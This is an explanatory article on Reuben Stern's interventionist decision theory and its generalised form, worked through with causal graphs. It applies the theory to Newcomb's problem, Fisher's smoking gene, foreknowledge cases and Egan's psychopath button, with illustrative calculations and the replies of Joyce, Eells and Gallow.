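# Reuben Stern's interventionist decision theory and causal models of Newcomb problems

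## What problem was Stern trying to solve?

Interventionist decision theory (IDT) is a rule for choosing between actions when the agent is unsure what causes what. Reuben Stern proposed it in *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) as a version of David Lewis's causal decision theory, restated with causal graphs, which are diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. Stern treats a decision as an intervention, an influence from outside the graph that fixes what the agent does regardless of the act's usual causes. A near-final version of the paper is a chapter of Stern's 2016 dissertation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*.

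### Newcomb's boxes and Fisher's gene

The debate that Stern joined goes back to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person stands before two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque. The person can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Some time earlier, a predictor with a remarkable record of success forecast the choice. On a forecast of one-boxing, the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box; on a forecast of two-boxing, the predictor left it empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs this way:

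| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the forecast was. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument for taking both. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for people who take both.

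Stern's own test case is less fanciful. In 1959 the statistician R. A. Fisher considered, without endorsing it, the hypothesis that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because some genetic feature causes both. Suppose someone who would enjoy smoking but worries about cancer learns from an oracle that this hypothesis is true and that smoking does not cause cancer. Stern asks whether this person should smoke.

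In both stories, an act is evidence for a state of the world that it does not cause. Taking one box is evidence that the million is there, and smoking is evidence that the smoker has the gene. Philosophers call this kind of choice a Newcomb problem.

### Evidence or influence

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected value, using probabilities conditional on the act. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, a later paper, writes the quantity to maximize as

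CEU(x) = Σ P(y | x) V(x, y)

where x is an act, the sum runs over states y, P(y | x) is the probability of the state given the act, and V(x, y) is the value of doing x in that state. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever way people choose. One-boxing then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing has 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box. By the same rule, someone who hates cancer enough should not smoke, because cancer is more probable given smoking than given abstaining.

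Causal decision theory (CDT) is the family of rules that evaluate an act only by what it would cause. An act can't change whether the million is in the box or which genes a person has, so causal decision theorists take both boxes and smoke. One-boxers often ask why two-boxers aren't rich if two-boxing is rational. Two-boxers usually reply that Newcomb's game rewards irrational people, who would have received another $1,000 had they taken both boxes. Lewis, a two-boxer, admitted that one-boxers could consistently reject this reply along with the rest of the two-boxers' doctrine.

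Stern's 2017 paper leaves that quarrel open. Its business is the form that CDT should take, supposing that one wants it.

### Lewis's formula and two complaints about it

Leonard Savage's classic formula of 1954 values an act by averaging over states of the world:

U(A) = Σ C(S) V(A, S)

Here C(S) is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, in state S. Savage's formula is reliable only when the states do not depend on the act, which for a causal decision theorist means that they do not causally depend on it. Stern gives the example of Iverson, a player who hates practice. Iverson would rather skip practice whether he is going to play well or badly, so he concludes that he should skip it. But how he plays depends partly on whether he practises. Restricting the formula to states that the agent's acts do not affect would leave an agent who is unsure what those acts affect without advice.

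Lewis's answer, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), was to move that uncertainty into the states themselves:

U(A) = Σ C(K) V(A, K)

K ranges over dependency hypotheses, each of which is a complete statement of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the available acts. A dependency hypothesis specifies the objective chance of every relevant event beyond the agent's control, and how each act would change the chances of events within the agent's control. In the smoking case, each dependency hypothesis that the agent takes seriously gives cancer the same chance whether or not the agent smokes. Smoking is the better choice under each hypothesis, so it is also better on average, however the agent's credence is divided among the hypotheses.

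Dependency hypotheses have to be complete because Iverson's trouble would return if an agent could influence which one is true. Lewis argued that this cannot happen. If an agent did have such influence, a fuller hypothesis that also described the influence would hold no matter what the agent did, and that fuller hypothesis would be the real dependency hypothesis.

In the 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, James Joyce objected that completeness makes the theory impossible for people to use, because nobody can hold a maximally specific account of the causal workings of the world in mind, let alone assign it a probability. People face "small world" decisions, in which they consider a few factors and ignore the rest. Joyce's remedy was a formula that gives the same answer however the agent divides up the possibilities. Stern accepts the objection but looks for a different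 remedy.

As Stern reads him, Lewis lets an agent work with counterfactual conditionals, such as "if I were to smoke, I would get cancer". Each conditional stands in for the whole set of complete hypotheses on which it is true. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already built a version of CDT from the probabilities of such conditionals. The method works only if the conditionals never "backtrack" from an effect to its causes. A causal decision theorist therefore has to rule out the natural reading on which, if someone were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it. Chance creates another difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with an unflipped coin. It may be false that the coin would have landed heads if it had been flipped, and also false that it would have landed tails. The probabilities of the two conditionals then do not add up to one.

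Ellery Eells objected that, even if these problems can be fixed, the counterfactual method gets the right answer in the smoking case for the wrong reason. The right reason is that the chance of cancer does not causally depend on whether one smokes. The method instead uses a consequence of that fact, that "if I smoked, I would get cancer" and "if I did not smoke, I would get cancer" are equally probable, which holds only under a suitable theory of conditionals. Stern agrees, and adds that most people have no view about the semantics of counterfactuals but can still see that their genes are beyond their control.

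Eells defended EDT rather than CDT, using the tickle defence, which Vassend (2022) explains in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* with the example of the smoking gene. If the gene works by producing an urge to smoke, an agent who notices the urge already has evidence of carrying the gene, and smoking adds no further evidence. Stern replies in *The Chances of Choices* that some correlations remain even when agents have this self-knowledge, for instance when the predictor also considers whether people follow through on their inclinations.

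Joyce's complaint seems harder to avoid than Eells's, because the limits of human attention are a problem on any account of causation. Eells's complaint applies to those who think, as Stern does, that one can reason directly from causal facts. It has less force against Lewis, who analysed causation itself in terms of counterfactuals, so that reasoning through conditionals was hardly a detour for him.

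### Causal graphs and interventions

Stern wanted hypotheses that had the same causal content as Lewis's but that a person could entertain. A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. The smoking case needs three variables: whether a person has the gene (G), whether they smoke (S) and whether they get lung cancer (LC).

S ← G → LC

The missing arrow between S and LC records the oracle's news that smoking does not cause cancer.

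The Causal Markov Condition connects such a graph to probabilities by assuming that each variable is probabilistically independent of its non-effects, given its direct causes. The only direct cause of S is G, and LC is not an effect of S. So among people with the gene, smokers and non-smokers get cancer at the same rate, and the same is true among people without it. In the population as a whole, smokers get more cancer because more of them have the gene. In Stern's everyday example of a common cause, sales of sunscreen and ice cream rise and fall together, but not among days with the same weather. The example also shows why the condition is plausible only for graphs that include the common causes of their variables. If a graph included sunscreen and ice cream sales but left out the weather, the condition would wrongly imply that the two are independent.

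Common effects work the other way round. Suppose Fiona eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers, so whether lunch was contaminated has no bearing on whether dinner was. If she then gets food poisoning and learns that lunch was clean, she should suspect dinner. Her illness is a *collider*, a variable that two arrows point to, and learning about it creates a correlation between its causes. If nobody knows the value of the collider, or of anything it causes, no correlation passes through it.

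An intervention on smoking, I, is one more cause of S:

I → S ← G → LC

Nothing in the graph causes I, and I directly causes nothing in the graph except S. It has a setting that makes the person smoke, a setting that makes the person abstain, and a setting for no intervention at all, which leaves S to its usual causes. The independence that causal decision theorists want now follows in a few steps:

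1. The only path from I to G runs through S, where the arrows from I and G meet. S is a collider on that path.
2. The agent is still deciding and does not yet know whether she will smoke, so the collider blocks the path. By the Causal Markov Condition, I is independent of G.
3. The only path from I to LC runs through the same collider, so I is independent of cancer too.
4. Between S and G there is a direct arrow and no collider to block it. The condition therefore allows smoking to be evidence of the gene, and in Fisher's story it is.

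In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(S = smoke) stands for an intervention that makes the person smoke. P(gene | smoke) is higher than P(gene), but P(gene | do(smoke)) equals P(gene). Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, illustrates the idea with a controlled trial. People who choose to take a substance may do so because they look after their health, but people who take it because an experimenter pays them are no more health-conscious than anyone else.

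Stern takes this notion of intervention from Pearl and from Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. The philosopher James Woodward, whom many readers associate with interventionism, is relevant here mainly as a defender of the Markov condition. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) argue that the condition is implicit in the view that people can use causes to manipulate their effects. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, holds that their proof is invalid and that its real premise is that any relation which passes a certain kind of test is causal. In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, Woodward defines an intervention on X relative to a particular effect Y, and his definition requires the intervention to be independent of any causes of Y that bypass X. In Stern's version, that independence follows from the place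 of I in the graph together with the Markov condition.

Neither definition requires a person to carry out an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process, with "no essential connection with human action". It is therefore a substantive question whether a human decision counts as an intervention.

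### One norm or two?

Meek and Glymour's *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) made that question central to decision theory. They proposed that everyone should use the EDT formula, and that the two camps disagree only about which event to put into it. Conditioning on *taking one box* gives the evidential answer, because that act correlates with the forecast. Conditioning on *intervening to take one box* gives the causal answer, because the intervention does not correlate with the forecast. On this view, the difference between EDT and CDT "does not turn on any difference in normative principles". The causal decision theorist believes that an intervention occurs when someone decides, and the evidential decision theorist believes otherwise. Meek and Glymour sided with neither camp. They thought that which recommendation to follow depends on what one believes about the causes at work in the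 particular decision.

In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2015, in print 2016), Hitchcock took up the proposal and extended it to stranger cases, with crystal balls and time travellers. Hitchcock also recommended drawing a causal model of any decision problem before arguing about it, to make the assumptions about its causal structure explicit. But the analysis covers only agents who are certain of a single causal model. Few people are that certain, and Lewis's formula, though demanding, was built for people who are not. Stern set out to combine the two approaches by keeping Lewis's average over rival hypotheses and using causal graphs to specify the hypotheses.

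## How does interventionist decision theory calculate what to do?

### The rule

IDT keeps the shape of Lewis's formula and changes what goes into it:

U(a) = Σ C(K) V(do(A = a), K)

A is the variable for the agent's act, and a is one of its settings, such as smoking. K ranges over causal hypotheses, each of which pairs a causal graph with a distribution of objective chances that obeys the Causal Markov Condition for that graph. C(K) is the agent's credence in K. V(do(A = a), K) is the value to the agent of intervening to do a if K is true. Where K leaves the outcome to chance, this is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances given the intervention.

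An agent who considers two graphs possible, with two possible chance distributions for each, has four hypotheses. To evaluate an act, she calculates its value under each hypothesis, multiplies that value by her credence in the hypothesis, and adds up the results.

The probabilities inside K have to be chances, not credences. Suppose an agent is 35% confident that X and Y are separate causes of Z, with no other connection between them. On that graph, the Markov condition makes X and Y independent. If the condition applied to her own credences, she would have to be 35% confident that she treats X and Y as independent. But, as Stern points out, she is unsure about the world, not about her own opinions. The distributions inside K are therefore candidates for the true chances, to which she would defer if she knew them.

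A chance distribution may also include a chance that the agent will smoke, and an agent who knows the chance that she will decide to smoke may seem to have nothing left to decide. Stern answers that if the graph has a variable for smoking but none for the intervention, this chance is only the chance that she will smoke out of habit if she never makes up her mind. If the graph does include the intervention, K can contain a set of distributions that assign different chances to her deciding either way.

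### The smoking case in numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Stern. Suppose 20% of people have Fisher's gene. Of those who have it, 80% smoke and 50% get lung cancer. Of those who lack it, 20% smoke and 5% get lung cancer. Smoking is worth +10 to the agent and cancer is worth −100.

In a group of 100 people, 32 smoke, and 16 of those smokers have the gene. A smoker's probability of cancer is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275. Only 4 of the 68 abstainers have the gene, so an abstainer's probability of cancer is about 0.076. EDT uses these conditional probabilities. IDT uses the probability of cancer given an intervention. Intervening leaves the probability of the gene at 0.2, so the probability of cancer is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14 for both acts.

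| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 10 − 27.5 = −17.5 | −7.6 |
| IDT | 10 − 14 = −4 | −14 |

The agent should abstain according to EDT and smoke according to IDT. The difference of 10 in the IDT row comes entirely from the pleasure of smoking. It doesn't depend on how common or deadly the gene is, so an agent who is sure of the graph can ignore her doubts about those figures.

The agent can also decline to intervene and let the usual causes determine whether she smokes. Stern welcomes this third option, though it departs from tradition. With these numbers, the agent would then smoke with probability 0.32, and the option would have an expected value of 3.2 − 14 = −10.8.

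Now take away the oracle, so that the agent is no longer sure that smoking is harmless. A rival hypothesis has an arrow from smoking to cancer, with a 0.3 chance of cancer if she smokes and 0.05 if she doesn't. Under the rival, smoking is worth 10 − 30 = −20 and abstaining −5. If her credence in the rival is p, then

U(smoke) = −4(1 − p) − 20p = −4 − 16p

U(abstain) = −14(1 − p) − 5p = −14 + 9p

The two are equal at p = 0.4, and above that she should abstain.

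EDT and IDT can also disagree in the opposite direction. Stern describes a case in which smoking does cause cancer, but a gene that makes people smoke also protects them from it, and the two effects cancel out exactly in the statistics. As an illustration, suppose half of people have the gene, with the same smoking rates as before. Smoking raises the chance of cancer from 0.05 to 0.20 for people with the gene, and from 0.30 to 0.45 for people without it. Smokers and abstainers both get cancer at a rate of 0.25, so EDT recommends smoking for the pleasure. IDT recommends abstaining, because smoking adds 0.15 to the agent's chance of cancer, an expected loss of 15, which outweighs the pleasure's value of 10.

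### What a small graph can leave out

Stern answers Joyce that anyone can keep three variables in mind. The graph S ← G → LC can be true even though it leaves almost everything out. It remains true if the gene causes cancer through diet, or if polluted air also causes cancer. A hypothesis over a few variables amounts to a disjunction of all the fuller hypotheses that agree with it, so the agent can reason about a small world without contradicting the larger one.

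As with sunscreen and ice cream, IDT's calculation works only if the graph includes every common cause of its variables. Suppose the agent had never thought of the gene and drew a graph with only smoking and cancer. The two are correlated, so the Markov condition requires an arrow between them, and since smoking comes first, the arrow has to run from smoking to cancer. IDT would then give −17.5 for smoking and −7.6 for abstaining, the same figures that causal decision theorists reject.

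Stern sympathizes with the objection that this asks too much. On Stern's view, an ideally rational agent would include anything she thinks might be a common cause and divide her credence over whether it is one. An agent who ignores such factors because the task is too hard may be excusable, but she falls short of the ideal. Stern suspects that a weaker requirement would do, since a remote common cause can be left out if the graph contains a nearer one that accounts for the correlation, but leaves the details for later. Joyce's complaint therefore still applies in a milder form, because people must think of the few relevant common causes even though they no longer need a complete account of the world.

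Lewis's remaining worry is that an agent might influence which hypothesis is true. Stern replies that a causal hypothesis already includes the effects of the agent's intervention. If that is not enough, one can require it to include any influence she has over which hypothesis is true. It would still need to include far less than everything.

### Why not condition on the intervention?

Meek and Glymour suggested keeping the EDT formula and conditioning on the intervention, which looks simpler than IDT. Stern argued that this fails when an agent knows what causes what but is unsure of the chances. Suppose she is certain that x and y have no causal connection, and divides her credence evenly between two chance distributions, Ch1 and Ch2. Her credences (Cr) should then be the average of the two, by what Lewis called the Principal Principle.

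| | x and y | x, not y | y, not x | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ch1 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Ch2 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Cr | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Ch1 gives x a chance of 0.4, y a chance of 0.2, and x and y together a chance of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so x and y are independent. They are also independent in Ch2, which gives them chances of 0.6 and 0.8. But they are dependent in the agent's credences, because Cr(x | y) is 0.28/0.5 = 0.56, while Cr(x | not y) is 0.44.

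The agent has made no mistake, as Stern's later example of two duelling meteorologists shows. Both treat rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai as independent. The pessimist gives each a chance of 0.8, the optimist gives each 0.4, and you have no idea which forecaster is right. If you see rain in New Orleans, you should trust the pessimist more, so your credence in bad air in Shanghai should rise from 0.6 to two-thirds, although the rain has no effect on the air.

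This matters for decisions if y is an intervention. Suppose, again for illustration, that y costs 5 and that x is a state worth 100, which y does nothing to bring about. Conditioning on the intervention gives 56 − 5 = 51 for doing y and 44 for not doing it, so the agent pays 5 merely for evidence that x holds. IDT gives 35 for doing y and 40 for not doing it under Ch1, and 55 and 60 under Ch2. The averages are 45 and 50, so she doesn't do y.

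To avoid this problem, Joyce suggested to Stern that an agent whose credences connect x with y in this way might not be facing a genuine decision. Stern saw no good reason to accept this. The agent is sure that nothing in her model determines her choice, and that seems enough to make the choice hers.

### Does the argument reach Pearl?

Stern's named target was Pearl's rule,

U(a) = Σ P(o | do(A = a)) V(o)

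where o ranges over outcomes. Stern objected that P(o | do(A = a)) has a definite value only relative to a causal model, so the rule saves the agent no work, and that it goes wrong when she mixes chance distributions as in the table.

The objection about mixing depends on when the agent averages. If she first computes P(x | do(y)) inside each model, she gets 0.4 under Ch1 and 0.6 under Ch2. With her even credences, these average to 0.5, so doing y is worth 50 − 5 = 45 and not doing it is worth 50. IDT gives the same values because V(do(A = a), K) is already the sum of P(o | do(A = a)) V(o) within K, and the result is the same whether one sums over outcomes or hypotheses first.

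This procedure gives the right results as long as the weights are the agent's unconditional credences in the models, although Stern, who mentioned it in a footnote, doubted that it would. The problematic value in the table arises because conditioning on y changes the weights. Her credence in Ch2 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which gives 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56. The argument therefore counts against merging the models into one set of credences and then conditioning on the intervention, which is how Meek and Glymour's suggestion would work for an uncertain agent. It doesn't count against Pearl's rule if the rule is read as an average across models. Stern has since made much the same distinction, noting that an expression with Pearl's do-operator "is not a true conditional probability, despite appearances".

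### Known chances and equal chances

Stern later also withdrew part of the case against conditioning. In a footnote to *The Chances of Choices*, published online in March 2024, Stern calls the earlier conclusion "somewhat hasty". Conditioning on interventions can work after all, given an extra assumption about the chances of an agent's own choices.

The reason lies in a result of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines that the 2017 argument had already used. Suppose x and y are independent in each of two distributions, and an agent mixes them with weights w and 1 − w. Then

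Cr(x and y) − Cr(x)Cr(y) = w(1 − w)(Ch1(x) − Ch2(x))(Ch1(y) − Ch2(y))

In the table, the right-hand side is 0.25 × (−0.2) × (−0.6) = 0.03. It would be zero if y had the same chance under both distributions, whatever they implied about x. Doing y would then be no evidence for either distribution, and so no evidence about x.

Stern proposes two conditions on genuine choice, either of which would secure this agreement. Chance Transparency requires the agent to be certain of the chance that she will choose each option. Some philosophers of action hold that people know what they are doing without observing themselves, and Stern suggests that such knowledge might extend to how likely one is to choose each option. Chance Indifference requires all the options to have equal chances, so each of two options would have a chance of 0.5. The idea is that a choice is not fully one's own if one option is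 already more likely than the others.

Both conditions are demanding. Knowing what one is about to do seems very different from knowing what the chance of doing it was. People also come to most choices with leanings from their upbringing, genes and personality, and Chance Indifference would count these leanings against the choice being genuine. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* (2026), a short summary of the argument for general readers, Stern accepts that someone may find the conditions too strong, and would regard that objection as the start of a new argument against causal decision theory's recommendations. Chance Transparency also brings Stern close to Joyce's reply, which the dissertation had rejected, because it too denies that the agent in the table has a genuine choice.

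IDT needs neither condition in ordinary cases, and Stern still regards it as a workable theory for people who doubt the conditions. Accepting IDT means giving up the evidential decision theorist's simple idea that one should do whatever makes good outcomes most probable.

Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu (2019), in *Subjective causal networks and indeterminate suppositional credences*, offer a rival reply. They would have the agent keep the candidate distributions as a set instead of averaging them into one. Each distribution in the set obeys the Markov condition, so the spurious correlation never appears. Stern agrees that this can be reasonable for an agent with no view about which distribution is more likely. But someone who is evenly split on whether a coin is fair or two-headed can surely be 75% confident of heads, and most defenders of imprecise credences accept this kind of averaging. Zhang,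 Seidenfeld and Liu leave open what to do when an agent has such higher-order probabilities. Stern's answer looks decisive for a user of IDT, who already has the weights because the formula requires a credence in each K.

### Knowing the outcome in advance

All of this assumes that the agent has no evidence about the effects of a choice she has yet to make. Stern calls a choice "exotic" when the agent does have such evidence, for instance from an oracle.

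Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be born underweight. Underweight babies do better if their mothers smoked, because the other cause of low weight is a more dangerous genetic condition. She would find smoking slightly unpleasant. Should she start?

I → S → W ← G

I is her intervention, S is smoking, W is the baby's weight and G is the genetic condition. W is a collider, since S and G both cause it, and she already knows the weight is low. Smoking would explain the low weight and so make the genetic condition less likely, even if she smokes by intervention. Conditioning on the intervention gives her a reason to smoke, but a causal decision theorist would tell her not to, since she can't change the baby's genes. The correlation remains even if the prior chances are known or equal. Stern borrows a starker example from Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will pick one of 1,000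 houses at random, and your crystal ball shows your front door broken down tomorrow. If you kick it down yourself, the probability that your house is burgled falls to 1 in 1,000.

Stern's remedy, published in *Mind* in 2021, is to treat the foreknown fact as the result of an intervention too. The mother should reason as if something outside the graph had set the baby's weight, independently of her smoking and the baby's genes. Her smoking then no longer explains the weight and is no evidence about the genetic condition, so she has no reason to smoke.

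She need not believe that this is how the low weight will come about. Stern justifies the procedure on the grounds that a genuine choice must be independent of everything the agent regards as settled, a condition with a precedent in the philosopher Frank Ramsey. When she deliberates, she should consider only the possibilities in which her choice is independent in this way. Stern later argued that Chance Indifference explains why. If her two options each start with a chance of 0.5, learning that the baby will be underweight pushes the chance of smoking above 0.5, and by that standard the choice is no longer genuine. Chance Transparency does not explain this, because an agent can be certain of the new, unequal chances.

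Stern acknowledges two drawbacks to this remedy. It departs from the Bayesian rule that one should condition on exactly what one has learned. It may also cut a link between the foreknown fact and background circumstances that affect what the act would cause, a problem Stern leaves open.

Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022, in print 2024), objects that the remedy holds foreknowledge fixed when it shouldn't. In one of Stern's cases, which Gallow targets, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle reveals that the agent's lungs will blacken. Stern advises her to smoke, because her lungs will blacken whatever she does. Gallow replies that the agent knows only that they will blacken, not that they will blacken whatever she does. Suppose she is very confident that nothing except smoking blackens lungs. If she smokes and dies of cancer, her choice killed her, and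 abstaining would have saved her.

In another of Gallow's examples, you can take $1 or $100, and an oracle tells you that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If you hold that fact fixed while you consider taking the $1, you end up $100 richer either way, so Stern's rule permits you to take the $1. Gallow thinks you should take the $100. On Gallow's view, deliberation can give you reason to doubt what you thought you knew, so you should begin to doubt the oracle if you find yourself reaching for the $1.

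Stern answers that in Gallow's cases the agent is certain that the evidence results from the choice she is making. She therefore has no genuine choice, the standards of practical rationality do not apply, and it doesn't matter what she does. This reply withdraws the bad advice about the $1 but offers no good advice in its place. It also doesn't fully answer the smoking case, where Gallow supposed that the agent was very confident, but not certain, that nothing else would blacken her lungs. If she leaves even a small probability that something else will, only that possibility counts on Stern's account, and the advice is still to smoke.

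## What does it say in Newcomb's problem, and must a choice be an intervention?

IDT's advice to smoke depended on treating the decision as an intervention. That assumption is harder to defend in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor is known for foreseeing people's decisions.

### The graph of the two boxes

Stern models Newcomb's problem with four variables: the agent's earlier behaviour or state of mind (B), the prediction (P), the act (A) and the money she receives (O).

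P ← B → A

P → O ← A

The prediction (P) comes before the act (A), so A doesn't cause P. The predictor foresees the choice without controlling it, so P doesn't cause A either. But P and A are correlated, and under the Causal Markov Condition two correlated variables must share a cause if neither causes the other, so P and A have a common cause, B.

As in the smoking case, intervening on the act gives no evidence about its usual cause, here B, and so none about the prediction. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the opaque box. Intervening to take one box has an expected value of $1,000,000q, and intervening to take both has an expected value of $1,000,000q + $1,000. According to IDT, she should take both boxes whatever q is.

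The arrows alone do not give this result, since the ordinary act is still evidence for the million. Stern concedes this at the end of the dissertation's version of the 2017 paper. Causal decision theorists get their verdicts only if anyone who genuinely chooses has to think of her own decision as an intervention, which Stern calls "a substantial thesis about the nature of choice". Stern does not defend the thesis there, and offers IDT for decisions in which agents do see themselves that way.

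### Three predictors

In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern (2019) argued that agents can fail to intervene in more than one way and can reasonably be unsure whether they are intervening. An early version of the argument, in the dissertation, depends on why the predictor succeeds and fails. An agent can regard herself as intervening only if she believes that something outside the graph influences her act and that the intention she forms by deliberating is one of those influences.

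Suppose the predictor is perfect in the sense that its prediction matches the act in every possible case, not just in 100 out of 100 past cases. If the agent's intention could set her act independently of B, the act and the prediction would differ in some possible cases. They never do, so her intention cannot be an intervention. She is certain to get $1,000,000 if she takes one box and $1,000 if she takes both, and Stern thinks she should take one.

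It would be natural to conclude that a single error makes two-boxing rational again. Stern's next predictor is right 95% of the time, and nothing explains the errors. They are pure chance, so each individual act has a 95% chance of matching the prediction. An intervention would break that pattern, because the chance of an act that the agent set independently of B would not depend on the prediction. So she can't intervene here either, and the EDT calculation applies:

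- One box: 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000
- Both boxes: 0.95 × $1,000 + 0.05 × $1,001,000 = $51,000

A predictor's errors need not help the agent, even if they have a cause. For example, a predictor might be right 95% of the time and err only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The agent doesn't control the air pressure, and her deliberation has nothing to do with the errors, so Stern again advises taking one box.

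The standard story doesn't specify which of these predictors the agent faces. It also leaves unclear whether the predictor is reliable about people in general or about this agent in particular. Stern thinks that if the predictor is reliable about this agent in particular, intervention is ruled out from the start. If it is reliable about people in general, the agent might be an exception, but she would need some reason to think so.

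### Is there anything left to decide?

Many philosophers would say that an agent who cannot intervene has no decision to make. J. L. Mackie said this about the case with a perfect predictor, and Stern reads Pearl as holding the same view. Ellery Eells and James Joyce said something similar about Bas van Fraassen's version of the problem, in which the predictor also foresees whether people carry out their decisions.

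Stern's answer comes from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A person wavering between the boxes may despair that the psychologist already knows the outcome, but Dummett wrote that "it will not help me to decide", and it doesn't excuse anyone from deciding. The agent doesn't know what she will do, but she knows that if she decides to take one box, she will. By deciding, she therefore rules out a possibility that was open as far as she knew, and Stern thinks this is enough for a decision. Dummett allowed that the question of what to choose would be pointless for someone who believed that her attempt to take one box would fail whenever the box was empty. Stern adds that it would also be pointless if she already knew the prediction.

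Stern also argues that there is already a truth about what anyone will do in five minutes, yet people still deliberate. This point is weaker, because a truth about what I will do need not compel me to do it.

Dummett's argument shows that the agent has a decision to make, but not that she should make it by considering what her choice would be evidence for. A two-boxer can agree that she is deciding and still point out that the million is either there or not. Dummett replies that after taking one box, he may be entitled to say that he would have got $1,001,000 by taking both, but that this is only a remark about how people use counterfactual conditionals. Before choosing, he says, he would be a fool to ignore how probable it is that taking both will bring only $1,000. Two-boxers deny this last claim, so the reply is unlikely to persuade them.

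### Averaging the two calculations

Meek and Glymour's advice was to work out whether one is intervening and calculate accordingly. But an agent who knows only that the predictor is right 95% of the time, and can't find out why, may be unable to tell. Stern first considers a hybrid rule for her, in which C is her credence that she is intervening:

U(x) = C Σ P(y | do(x)) V(y) + (1 − C) Σ P(y | x) V(y)

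The sums run over outcomes y. In Newcomb's problem the two calculations give these values:

| | If intervening | If not intervening |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000q | $950,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000,000q + $1,000 | $51,000 |

Taking both boxes gains $1,000 if she is intervening and loses $899,000 if she is not. It is the better choice only if

1,000C > 899,000(1 − C)

which means that C must exceed 899/900, or about 99.9%. The probability q appears in both rows of the first column and cancels out.

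Where might such a credence come from? Stern imagines 100 players, ten of whom have been given libertarian free will without knowing it. The predictor has to guess about those ten and gets half of them right, which accounts for all five errors. Each player should then be 10% confident that she is intervening, far below the threshold. (Strictly, the predictor is always right about the other 90, so for someone who is not intervening the values are $1,000,000 and $1,000. With those figures the threshold rises to 999/1,000.)

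The hybrid rule fails when an agent knows something about *how* she might fail to intervene. In one example, Moriah wants to dress as a zombie for Halloween and thinks the costume needs yellowish skin, so she plans to dye hers. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but it doesn't influence her plan. She also knows that children who are weirdly obsessed with Halloween tend to have yellowish skin and to be ostracized at school, though the skin colour doesn't cause the ostracism.

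fatigue ← iron deficiency → yellowish skin ← obsession → ostracism

Moriah doesn't know whether she is obsessed. If she is, the obsession may be part of why she wants to dye her skin, in which case her intention is not an intervention on this graph.

Suppose that 10% of children suffer from fatigue, but 30% of those with yellowish skin do, and that Moriah is 50% confident that she is intervening. Under the hybrid rule, her probability of fatigue if she uses the dye is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2. It should be 0.1, because if she is not intervening, the reason is the obsession and not her iron levels. The hybrid rule treats every failure to intervene alike, so it includes every correlation that yellowish skin has.

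### Evaluating the intention

Stern's solution is generalized interventionist decision theory (GIDT):

U(x) = Σ P(K) V(I = i_x, K)

P(K) is the agent's credence in the causal hypothesis K. I is now a variable for the agent's intention, and i_x is the intention to do x. The formula allows the intention to be an intervention under some hypotheses but not others. On some of Moriah's graphs nothing causes her intention, and on others her obsession does. She gives no credence to any graph on which iron deficiency causes it. Under each hypothesis she works out the chances of the outcomes given her intention, then averages over the hypotheses as in IDT. The risk of ostracism counts against the dye to the extent that she thinks her obsession is causing her intention, and fatigue doesn't count at all.

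GIDT and IDT give the same advice to an agent who is certain that she is intervening. Stern assumes throughout that people do what they intend to do, so any uncertainty about whether she is intervening concerns only where her intention comes from.

Whether an intention is an intervention also depends on how much the graph includes. Moriah's intention is an intervention if the graph contains only iron deficiency, skin colour and fatigue. On a complete graph of the universe, no intention could be an intervention, because nothing would be left outside the graph to intervene. Stern thinks GIDT is better for allowing for this, whereas a user of IDT would have to reason as an intervener even then. But the more of the world an agent includes among the causes of her intention, the closer GIDT brings her to evidential reasoning about intentions rather than acts.

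### The button and the cigarette

In 2007 Andy Egan published a case that troubled many causal decision theorists. An agent can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. She wants them all dead, provided that she is not one of them, and she believes that only a psychopath would press the button, perhaps because a single genetic condition causes both psychopathy and button-pressing. Most philosophers think that she should not press it. But an intervention to press the button would not be evidence that she has the condition, so IDT recommends pressing if she starts out confident enough that she is not a psychopath.

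GIDT gives the popular answer, which is not to press, because the agent is sure that an intention to press would come from the condition and so expects to die if she forms it. Stern adds a version in which 1% of those who press the button act from libertarian free will, and the agent does not know whether she has it. Pressing then looks slightly better, but probably still not good enough.

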